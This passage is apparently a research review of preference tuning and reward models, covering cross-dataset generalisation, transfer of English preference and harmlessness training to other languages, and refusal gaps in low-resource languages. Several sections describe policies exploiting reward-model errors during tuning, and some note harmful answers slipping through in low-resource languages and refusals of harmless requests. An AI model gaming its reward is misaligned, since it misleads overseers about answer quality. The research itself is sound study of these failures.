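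The summarisation results also help to separate the causes. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit posts to 71.6% on news, where human raters also agree with one another less. But best-of-16's performance dropped as much on news as the supervised model's did. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model still worked almost perfectly and that the problem was the model writing the summaries. The cause looks more like missing ability than changed inputs, although the reference summaries also changed, as they did in the DPO paper's news test.

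Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each post and found much less variety after RLHF than after supervised tuning. For OPT 6.7B, the largest model in a second family, variety of wording was 0.07 after RLHF and 0.79 after supervised tuning, and variety of meaning was 0.06 and 0.45. When they instead took one summary from each of many posts, that model scored the same after either method. They saw no meaningful difference in variety in instruction following, possibly because their measures suit short texts better. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced variety further.

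Later work supports some of these findings. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024) tested a newer preference-tuning method on the same move from Reddit posts to news. The method's wins exceeded its losses by 67.6 percentage points against a supervised model, 52.9 against PPO and 16.5 against DPO. So preference tuning can keep a large advantage over supervised tuning on a related task, but how large depends on the method.

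Other results suggest that supervised tuning did badly partly because of its data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models trained with supervised tuning matched or beat those trained with reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once their training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, supervised tuning generalises to new problems when the training data cover the methods needed to solve them. Both results make it less likely that RLHF has a general advantage that supervised tuning cannot match, although neither is about human preferences.

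The evidence on variety is also more mixed now. In mathematics, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that supervised tuning and reinforcement learning both made answers less varied, with a much larger drop from reinforcement learning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that output was too uniform or too varied depending on the model and dataset. They also cite work in which some model families lost the most variety during supervised tuning and others during DPO. Preference tuning may narrow output partly because raters prefer familiar-sounding text, a tendency known as typicality bias.

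### Reward models on other English datasets

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) provides a more direct test. It compares reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF and three other preference datasets, using the same benchmark, RewardBench. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, SafeRLHF on safety and HH-RLHF on reasoning, whatever the number of training pairs.

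HH-RLHF's lead on reasoning is surprising because the dataset consists of conversations, while RewardBench's reasoning pairs include code. This is some evidence that what a reward model learns from conversation can be useful elsewhere. But ranking first of four does not mean that the accuracy was high, and a shortcut that happened to favour correct programs would have produced the same ranking.

Larger training sets improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but on most RewardBench tasks they made little difference or made results worse. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. One would expect this if extra pairs mainly teach a reward model the standards and patterns of one dataset.

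Noisy labels are probably not the main explanation. Shen and colleagues reversed some of the labels at random, and the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs and RewardBench barely fell until 30 to 40% of the labels were reversed. The models became less confident but usually still ranked the answers correctly. However, random reversals differ from mistakes that come from a habit the labellers share.

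Switching datasets usually changes both the prompts and the source of the answers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tests these changes separately and reports limited generalisation in the implicit reward models that DPO produces. The distinction matters for tuning because a policy's answers change as it learns, even when the prompts stay the same.

A policy tuned on one English dataset can also keep its advantage on others. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) trained policies on HH-RLHF and tested them without further training on other alignment and safety datasets. Its method generally beat standard RLHF, except in a few difficult combinations of dataset and rival method. Another reward model, RM-Gemma-7B, scored the responses, so the results on the safety datasets call for some caution. When Huo and colleagues probed the smaller RM-Gemma-2B, they could detect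 harmlessness only 54.5% of the time.

### Telling the causes apart

To find out why a model does badly in Swahili, researchers could translate preference pairs that already have English labels and ask Swahili speakers to choose again. A second group of English speakers should relabel the originals, because people often disagree even in one language. If the translations are sound and the Swahili speakers depart from the old labels much more often than the new English group does, they are judging the answers by a different standard. If both groups agree with the old labels equally often but the reward model is less accurate on the translations, the change in inputs is causing the failure. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) includes a test of this second kind, varying the language of the prompts and answers.

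To test whether a model lacks the ability to answer well in Swahili, people would have to read many of its answers to each prompt and pick out the best. If even the best of 100 is poor, better preference data will not help much. If some answers are good but the reward model gives worse ones higher scores, the problem is in the scoring. For code, researchers can run the programs instead of asking people which ones work.

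The policy's exploitation of errors in the reward model becomes visible only during tuning. To detect it, researchers could save copies of the policy at regular intervals and have Swahili speakers compare their answers. If the answers improve at first and then get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising, the policy is exploiting errors. If the reward model misjudged Swahili or applied the wrong standard from the start, even the earliest copies should show little improvement.

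## Does preference tuning in English make answers better in other languages?

Preference tuning "in English" can mean two things. Developers may train a reward model on English judgements, have the policy write answers in Spanish, and tune it towards the answers that the reward model scores highly. Or they may tune only on English prompts and answers and hope that the policy's Spanish also improves. Reusing English judgements has worked in most experiments, though nearly always in languages with plenty of text. Tuning on English alone gives smaller and less reliable gains.

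### Reusing English judgements

Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to tune policies in another. For summarisation, they used human ratings of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. For dialogue, they used human choices between replies in English, Spanish and Russian, and tried only best-of-n because reinforcement learning did not work on that dataset. Each policy had already learned from worked examples in its own language, so only the preferences came from another language.

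For some of the language pairings, native or advanced speakers compared answers from before and after tuning. In the best cases, they preferred the tuned model's answers just over 70% of the time. They judged 100 or 250 prompts per pairing, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points. For the remaining pairings, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were used as judges, and their ratings generally showed improvements too.

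An alternative to reusing a reward model from another language is to machine-translate the preference data and train a new one in the target language. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches for best-of-n summarisation. Averaged over all 30 language pairings, policies using the foreign reward model won 58.8% of comparisons, and those using the one trained on translations won 57.5%. The difference is small, but reuse also takes less work because a single reward model can serve every language.

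More surprisingly, tuning with a reward model trained on ratings in another language sometimes produced better answers than tuning with one trained on human ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that the mistakes of a reward model from another language are harder to exploit. For example, if a Spanish reward model overrates a stock Spanish phrase, a Spanish policy can easily learn to repeat it. If an English reward model overrates an English phrase, the Spanish policy will hardly ever write that phrase, so the mistake does little harm.

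The evidence for this is only suggestive. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in reward models' scores in their own language, against 63% in other languages. The reward models trained on translations also did slightly worse, which would fit if they shared the target language's exploitable phrases, but bad translations could also have caused this.

Some of what transferred may have been a preference for longer answers. In dialogue, the reward models agreed with a rule based only on length on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracy alone. Their accuracy in a language was also a poor predictor of how much they improved answers in that language. English was most often the best source language, but neither the similarity of two languages nor the amount of training data predicted which pairs of languages would work.

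Summaries got substantially worse when Wu and colleagues replaced the worked examples in the target language with translated ones, partly because the examples for different languages came from different kinds of text, such as news articles and how-to guides. A developer with English preference data therefore still needs good Spanish examples to get good Spanish answers.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made a similar comparison with newer models and broader tasks. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs and translated them by machine into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained one reward model on each version and tested it on translations of RewardBench. The English-trained models were more accurate in all four languages, by about 3 to 6 points on average. These are the differences for the reward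 models built on Llama 3.2 3B, in percentage points:

| Test language | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |

The averages hide how badly the English-trained model did in Chinese chat, where it was right only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The version built on Qwen2.5 3B did little better, at 58.7%. English training came out ahead on average in Chinese only because of the reasoning pairs, which include code and mathematics. Without those pairs, it did slightly worse on average for both models.

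Hong and colleagues argue that English training does less damage to what the model already knows about other languages. They fed the same passage to each reward model in five languages and measured how similar its internal representations were. The English-trained models stayed closest to the original model, while Korean training made the representations of the five languages most alike. A simpler possibility is that machine translation spoiled some of the training pairs, especially those containing code or calculations. All the non-English training data were translations, so the experiment shows that English originals work better than machine translations of them, but not that English judgements work better than those of Korean speakers.

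The English reward model also did at least as well as the target-language one when used for tuning, in every language tested, with a tie in Chinese. Hong and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on the pairs. Tuning with the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish.

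*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) extended this approach to more European languages. Its reward model was built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preferences. For each prompt, the policy generated 64 answers in the target language. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. This method only requires the reward model to rank answers in the same language, such as Danish, correctly against each other.

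Researchers tuned two models, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter model from the Aya family, and compared each with its starting version on 498 open-ended prompts per language. Under one judge model, the tuned EuroLLM won in all seven main languages, with win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. The tuned Aya model's win rates ranged from 55.5% to 66.3%. Under a second judge model, the gains were smaller, and the tuned Aya model did slightly worse than its starting version in Danish and English. The prompts included coding and creative writing, and EuroLLM improved on both in nearly every language. Separate training runs in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh also produced models that beat the starting model. This is encouraging for smaller languages, but all four use the Latin alphabet, and no human raters checked any of the results.

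### Accuracy outside English

Even if a reward model trained on English is the best one available for Korean, it may judge Korean less accurately than English. To measure this gap, Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. They removed prompts with several translation errors and prompts that depend on concepts specific to English. Native speakers judged samples in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, and their choices matched the original labels 80 to 87% of the time before this clean-up and 94 to 98% afterwards. Part of that rise came from discussing the disagreements with the annotators, some of whom had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, so the final figures are not an independent check.

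All the reward models did worse outside English. The scores of generative models, which write out a comparison before giving a verdict, fell by about 3% on average and at most 6%. Those of classifiers and the implicit reward models that come from DPO fell by more than 8% on average, and the worst fell by more than 13%. Some models' scores also varied widely between languages. The DPO-tuned Tülu 2 13B scored 73.6% in German and 57.5% in Persian, while GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

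Among the ten best models, the average loss was 6.2 points on chat, 6.0 on safety, 5.6 on harder chat and 2.3 on reasoning. Reasoning probably suffers least because a Python program is much the same whether the question is in German or Persian. The chat average combines the generative models, which all lost less than 3 points, with the two classifiers and Tülu 2, which lost between 10 and 21. Accuracy was 1 to 3% higher with Google Translate than with a weaker translation system, so some of the gap reflects poorly translated test items.

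Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a reward model makes the same choices in both languages. Suppose that it is right on 80% of pairs in English and on 80% in Indonesian. It may be wrong about the same pairs each time, in which case the language made no difference. But if its mistakes in the two languages are independent, it makes the same choice on only

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

of the pairs, so translating the text reverses nearly a third of its verdicts. Gureja and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In this example chance agreement is 0.5, if the better answer comes first half the time, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36.

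Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B across the languages, averaging 76.6% against 71.8%, but the Llama model's choices matched its English ones more often. Frequent reversals between languages suggest that a reward model is responding to wording rather than content, and a policy tuned with it could learn different habits in each language. But some reversals are correct. Gureja and colleagues found pairs on which human verification in another language reversed the English preference, so a reward model that made the same choice in both languages would be wrong in one of them.

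Newer reward models have narrowed the gap. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Their earlier R3 models had learned from English alone. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter versions with the Qwen3 model that both started from:

| Model | English accuracy | Average over 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, before reward training | 89.7% | 88.5% |
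| R3, trained on English | 91.0% | 88.1% |
| mR3, trained on 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% |

English training raised accuracy in English but lowered it slightly in other languages, while multilingual training raised it in both. The differences are only a point or two, and mR3 also had far more training examples than R3. The choice of base model now seems to matter more than the language of the preference data. Even the untrained Qwen3 scores well above GPT-4 Turbo, which topped the original M-RewardBench ranking with 83.5%.

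### Why a less accurate reward model can still help

These results may seem to conflict. Tuning improves answers in other languages, yet the reward models that guide it are less accurate there. But the experiments compare different things:

| Comparison | Usual result |
|---|---|
| A tuned policy and its starting model, in the same language | The tuned policy gives better answers |
| Reward models trained on English and on translated data, tested in the same language | The English-trained one is at least as good |
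| One reward model, tested in English and in another language | It is less accurate outside English |

All three can be true at once. If a policy writes one good and one poor answer to every question, in both English and Korean, a user who sees one at random gets the good answer half the time. If a reward model chooses instead, and is right 90% of the time in English and 75% in Korean, tuning has helped users of both languages but opened a 15-point gap between them. The benefit disappears only when the reward model's accuracy falls to 50%, which is why the 54.7% in Chinese chat is more worrying than an ordinary drop of 5 points.

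Anugraha and colleagues got similar results when they used mR3 to run DPO on a larger Qwen3 model. Its win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 49.1% to 57.3% in English and from 39.1% to 45.2% over 23 languages. Answers in other languages improved, but the gap with English did not clearly change. It went from 10 points to about 12, and the English figures have a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Tuning with Nemotron, another multilingual reward model, gave a higher win rate over the 23 languages (47.0%), although Nemotron was slightly less accurate than mR3 on M-RewardBench.

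The two-answer example also leaves out longer optimisation, which lets the policy exploit more of the reward model's errors in languages where the reward model is less accurate.

### Tuning on English alone

In the experiments so far, the policy was tuned in the language it was tested in. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when it is not. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had instruction tuning in 23 languages but no preference tuning. They tuned one version on 50,000 English prompts and another on the same number spread over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. On each set of prompts, they tried both DPO and RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm simpler than PPO.

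GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the original Aya on 200 test prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% does not mean that the model got worse. The table therefore gives net gains, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Tuning data | Method | Net gain in English | Net gain in languages not used in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 18.5 | 2.0 |
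| English only | RLOO | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Five languages | DPO | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 25.0 | 19.4 |

With DPO, very little of the improvement from English tuning carried over to the other 22 languages. The net gain of 2 points has a margin of error of nearly 3 even if all 4,400 comparisons were independent, so the true effect could be zero. RLOO's gain of about 7 points is more convincing. The English results are much noisier, since 200 prompts give a margin of error of about 12 points.

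Adding four languages to the training more than doubled RLOO's gain in languages it had not been trained on. The two sets of unseen languages differ slightly (22 and 18 languages), but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. RLOO needed no new human judgements, because the policy generated its own answers to the Turkish and Vietnamese prompts, and the reward model that scored its English answers scored those too. English-only tuning was limited more by the lack of training in other languages than by the lack of preferences from their speakers.

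For each non-English prompt in the DPO data, one answer was translated from English and the other was written by a model directly in that language. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so DPO may have improved the model partly by teaching it to avoid text that sounds translated, which English pairs could not do.

More languages and more data did not always help. Spreading the 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages raised DPO's average net gain from 4.7 to 9.9 but lowered RLOO's from 18.6 to 16.0. In the largest RLOO run, with 230,000 prompts, answers got much worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, and that covering 23 languages gave it more opportunities to do so.

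English-only DPO looks better in the *CroCo* experiments, at least on tests with fixed answers. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tuned EuroLLM on English pairs alone and tested it in six other languages on reading comprehension, knowledge and other tasks. Scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.8 points. Tuning on pairs in each target language changed scores by between −1.3 and +3.6 points, and did better than English-only tuning in four of the six languages. Its higher overall average depends on Italian, which had only three test sets. Without Italian, English-only tuning has a slightly higher average. These tests are better at detecting damage to a model's abilities than at measuring whether people would like its answers. DPO did little such damage, whereas supervised tuning on translated data lowered scores by up to 11 points.

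Another approach uses the model's own English answers as a guide. In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each prompt 30 times in every training language. They took the English answer most consistent with the other English answers as the reference. In Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, they used the answer most consistent with this reference as the chosen answer and the least consistent as the rejected one. On mathematics questions, a version that also used the known correct answers raised Llama 3.2 3B's average accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4% across five languages not used in training. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 58.4% in Swahili but barely changed in Thai.

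The same paper tests code prompts in seven languages, including two that were absent from training, Bengali and German. It reports improvements on code, mathematics and general instructions. For code, it measures consistency by comparing the text of two programs after stripping comments and renaming variables. This makes training pairs easy to build, but two similar programs can share the same bug, and a correct solution can look nothing like the English one. The method also treats the English answer as the standard, which makes more sense for arithmetic than for questions on which Russian and English speakers might want different answers.

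*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, though not necessarily on human preferences, to train separate models in eleven languages. Much of the improvement carried over between languages, but training in English often did not help other languages the most. For two Qwen models, training in Bengali helped Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. Swahili and Telugu, which had the least data, gained less from training in other languages and more from training in their own.

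### Dialects and national opinions

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine 7-billion-parameter chat models that developers had already released. The models came from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and included intermediate versions where these were public. This let them separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of preference tuning, and supervised tuning usually had the larger effect.

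On reading comprehension in nine languages, the finished chat models improved in most languages and never got significantly worse. Results were more mixed when the models had to extract an answer from a passage. Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Tülu probably did better than Zephyr because of its worked examples. About 13% of them were in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to build an English model, while 99.9% of Zephyr's were in English. Every chat model got worse in Bengali on the extraction test, and only 71 of Tülu's 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. Tülu's multilingual gains are therefore probably due to its non-English examples rather than to English preference tuning.

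Tuning can also help some dialects of English more than others. Ryan and colleagues gave the models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before tuning, the models guessed about equally badly for all three groups, with a gap of around 1 point. Tuning improved accuracy for every group, but the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points. In one Mistral model, supervised tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference tuning changed accuracy much less, though in Zephyr it added a further significant gain for American English.

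The models' answers to opinion questions also moved towards those of Americans. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. After tuning, the models' answers were closer to US opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Every model's answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, and closer to Americans' afterwards. Whether this makes answers worse depends on the question, but a Nigerian user asking about family or religion may well find them worse.

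A biased reward model does not always pass its bias on to the language model it is used to tune. Starling's reward model scored answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of the countries correlated at 0.85 with how favourably Americans rated them in a 2023 Gallup poll. But the language model tuned with it ranked the countries roughly as the Mistral model it was built on did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up during tuning, so the reward model had little influence on the answers. This would also explain why Dang and colleagues' English-only DPO did so little for other languages.

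### Which languages and tasks remain untested?

The best human evidence comes from Wu and colleagues and covers a few pairs of well-resourced languages. Anugraha and colleagues recruited 20 native speakers of 12 languages, some of them low-resource, but asked them to rate the reward model's reasoning rather than the tuned model's answers. The other win rates in this section come from judge models, which may have language biases. In these experiments, no one asked speakers of Hausa, Igbo or Swahili whether a tuned model answers them better than the model it started from.

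M-RewardBench doesn't fill this gap, because none of its 23 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa. Some of the tuning experiments include Swahili, but usually with mathematics or reading questions that have one right answer. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) includes Swahili and Bengali preference pairs translated from 3,000 English ones. The labels still record which English answer was better, so they cannot show where Swahili speakers would disagree.

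Most of the open-ended test prompts are translations too. Dang and colleagues' test set leaves out instructions that refer to a particular culture or place, so a model could do well on it and still give poor advice about a Kenyan school exam or a Vietnamese land dispute. Only culture-specific benchmarks would detect such failures. Researchers have hardly tested long conversations, messages that mix two languages, or dialects of languages other than English. The multilingual results for code and creative writing cover mainly European languages, plus Chinese and Bengali for code.

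Neither Wu and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues trained their reward models on HH-RLHF. Their results make it plausible that the dataset's helpfulness preferences would carry over to Spanish or Italian. But its labels are noisy and many of its chosen answers are poor, and it would take an experiment to find out how much these flaws carry over too.

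## Does harmlessness training in English protect users of other languages?

Harmlessness training in English partly protects users of other languages. The protection is fairly strong for some behaviours, such as avoiding abusive language, and weakest for refusals in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Partial transfer is a bigger problem for refusals than for helpfulness, because a small gain in helpfulness in Hausa is still worth having, but a model that refuses a dangerous request in English and fulfils it in Hausa is not safe in Hausa.

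### The direct test on HH-RLHF

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) first measured the problem by giving GPT-4 the same harmful requests in 18 languages. Between 0 and 2% of its on-topic answers were harmful in the nine high-resource languages, such as French and Turkish, compared with 25 to 38% in the nine low-resource languages, such as Igbo and Maori.

They then tried to close this kind of gap by training Meta's Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, which they machine-translated into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They trained one version to imitate safe answers. They then trained a second version from the first with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on the translated preference pairs. GPT-4 classified English translations of the answers as harmful,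 refusals or irrelevant.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | On topic, high-resource | On topic, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

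Supervised tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then reversed much of the improvement in both groups. The reward model's accuracy may partly explain this. It ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance.

The harmful rates exclude irrelevant answers, which made up most of what the untuned and newly tuned models wrote. Multiplying each language's harmful rate by its on-topic rate gives the share of *all* requests that received a harmful answer. For the untuned model, this share averages about 25% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. Supervised tuning lowered the high-resource share to 22% and left the low-resource share at about 20%, so the tuned model gave harmful answers about as often in both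 groups. Many requests in low-resource languages failed only because the model did not produce a relevant answer. GPT-4's results are more worrying because it stayed on topic at least 65% of the time in every language.

Shen and colleagues also trained on English alone, which is closest to how most researchers use HH-RLHF. This made harmful responses much less common in English, but helped little or not at all in other languages. Supervised tuning halved the harmful rate in English, from 86% to 43%. The average fell only from 75% to 71% in the other four high-resource languages, and rose from 80.4% to 81.6% in the low-resource ones. After adding reinforcement learning, the rates were 60% in English, 70% in the other high-resource languages and 79.2% in the low-resource ones.

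### Is pretraining the bottleneck?

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two groups of languages to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Before safety training, the harmful rates in the two groups were only 3 points apart. After supervised tuning on data balanced across languages, they were 13 points apart. Training on Kamba alone did not lower the harmful rate in Kamba, which went from 74% to 75%. They conclude that the model had been pretrained on too little text in languages like Kamba to learn much from safety examples written in them.

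They tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual text that included low-resource languages. After the same supervised tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2. In high-resource languages it was 55.0%, compared with 57.4%. Both rates were 2.4 points lower, so the gap between low- and high-resource languages stayed at 13.2 points. If a shortage of low-resource text had caused the gap, the extra text should have helped those languages more. ALMA may not have had enough of it to make a difference, but the result doesn't support their explanation.

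Poor translation could also produce these results. The same machine translation system was used to translate the training data and the test requests, and to translate the answers back into English for GPT-4 to judge. If that system handles Kamba badly, the model learned from garbled examples, and GPT-4 may have misjudged some of the answers. The flaws in HH-RLHF make this worse, since a model can't learn much about refusing from a poorly translated answer that was already flawed in English.

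### Toxicity training that did transfer

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) had a narrower goal and got a very different result. They ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models the openings of toxic passages in 17 languages and had them write 25 short continuations of each. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For five other models, it fell from 46–64% to 6–23%. Two of these were Llama models, which were pretrained mostly on English.

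The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers tuned under 2% of those models' parameters but all of mGPT's. Tuning also made the text somewhat less fluent and the larger models' output less varied.

To find out why English training worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text so far and, when active, makes certain next words more likely. Using English data, they identified 36 of 196,608 neurons that promote toxic words. Several of these promoted words with related meanings in many languages at once. One made sexual terms more likely in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages. The neurons also became active on toxic prompts in languages other than English.

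When the researchers reduced the activity of these 36 neurons directly, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English pairs also lowered the neurons' activity in every language, suppressing a mechanism that all the languages share.

If this explanation is right, the training should transfer best to languages that the model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with sentence retrieval. For a sentence in, say, Dutch, they checked whether the English sentence with the closest internal representation in the model had the same meaning. Toxicity fell more in languages with higher retrieval accuracy, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. With only 17 languages, the true correlation could be anywhere from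 about 0.4 to 0.9. But the test needs only 200 translated sentences and no tuning, so it is an easy way to predict where English training will fall short.

None of the 17 languages was low-resource, because the automatic toxicity scorer did not cover any low-resource languages. Based on the predictor, Hausa or Igbo would probably gain less, but nobody measured this.

### Why refusals may transfer less well

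To avoid toxic text, a model mainly has to make certain words less likely, which does not require understanding the whole prompt. Refusing a dangerous request is harder because the model has to recognise what the person wants, even when the request may contain only ordinary words, and then write a completely different kind of answer. Any drop in the probability of toxic words also makes toxic text rarer, whereas a slightly stronger tendency to refuse may change nothing if the tendency to comply is still stronger.

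The choice of languages can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Even in Spanish, English training on HH-RLHF reduced the harmful rate only from 79% to 73%. The quality of the preference pairs may matter more. Li and colleagues used pairs in which the two answers differed clearly in one respect, while HH-RLHF often pairs two bad answers.

A newer experiment suggests that refusals can transfer well when the data are clean. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built preference pairs in 12 European languages, with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. They ran DPO on two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had deliberately removed. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully after this training. The lower-resource languages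 are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text than Hausa or Kamba.

| Preference data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English preference pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. In the 8B model, it worked better in the lower-resource languages than training on pairs in all 12 languages. The 70B model was less consistent, and after English-only training it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages used twelve times as many pairs, so its advantage in the 70B model may come partly from the extra data.

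These models had learned to refuse before, so the English pairs may have restored an old behaviour instead of teaching a new one. This explanation is plausible for the 70B model, which after retraining answered 9.1% of requests harmfully in the lower-resource languages, compared with 4.4% for Meta's original. It fits the 8B model less well, because the retrained version was safer than Meta's original in those languages, answering 3.3% of requests harmfully compared with 18.5%.

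The models may have become safer partly in ways that made them less useful. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's answers written in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained only on harmful requests, where refusing was always the right answer, and their safety tests contained no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The low rates therefore cannot show whether the models also learned to refuse harmless requests.

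### Harm that models represent but do not refuse

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that when a model fails to refuse a harmful request in a low-resource language, it often still distinguishes the request internally from a harmless one.

In a test of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, the models refused on average 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In the low-resource group, Gemma 2 9B refused 70.3% and Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8%. The models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still partly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

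The researchers then averaged each model's internal state over harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference. They used this difference to score new requests by how closely the model's internal state resembled its state on harmful ones. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused.

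But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose a model usually refuses when the score is above 5, and harmful requests score about 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while harmless ones score 2 and 1. The score separates harmful from harmless requests in both languages, but the model would usually refuse only the harmful requests in English.

This suggests a repair that needs little data. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to set a new threshold. They strengthened the internal signal when a request scored above the threshold and removed it when a request scored below. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. In Qwen, about two-thirds of the remaining failures were requests that the method correctly flagged but the model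 still answered.

These results weaken the claim that pretraining is the bottleneck, at least for newer models. Pretraining had given them enough knowledge of Swahili and Khmer to separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, but the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it did not carry over from English.

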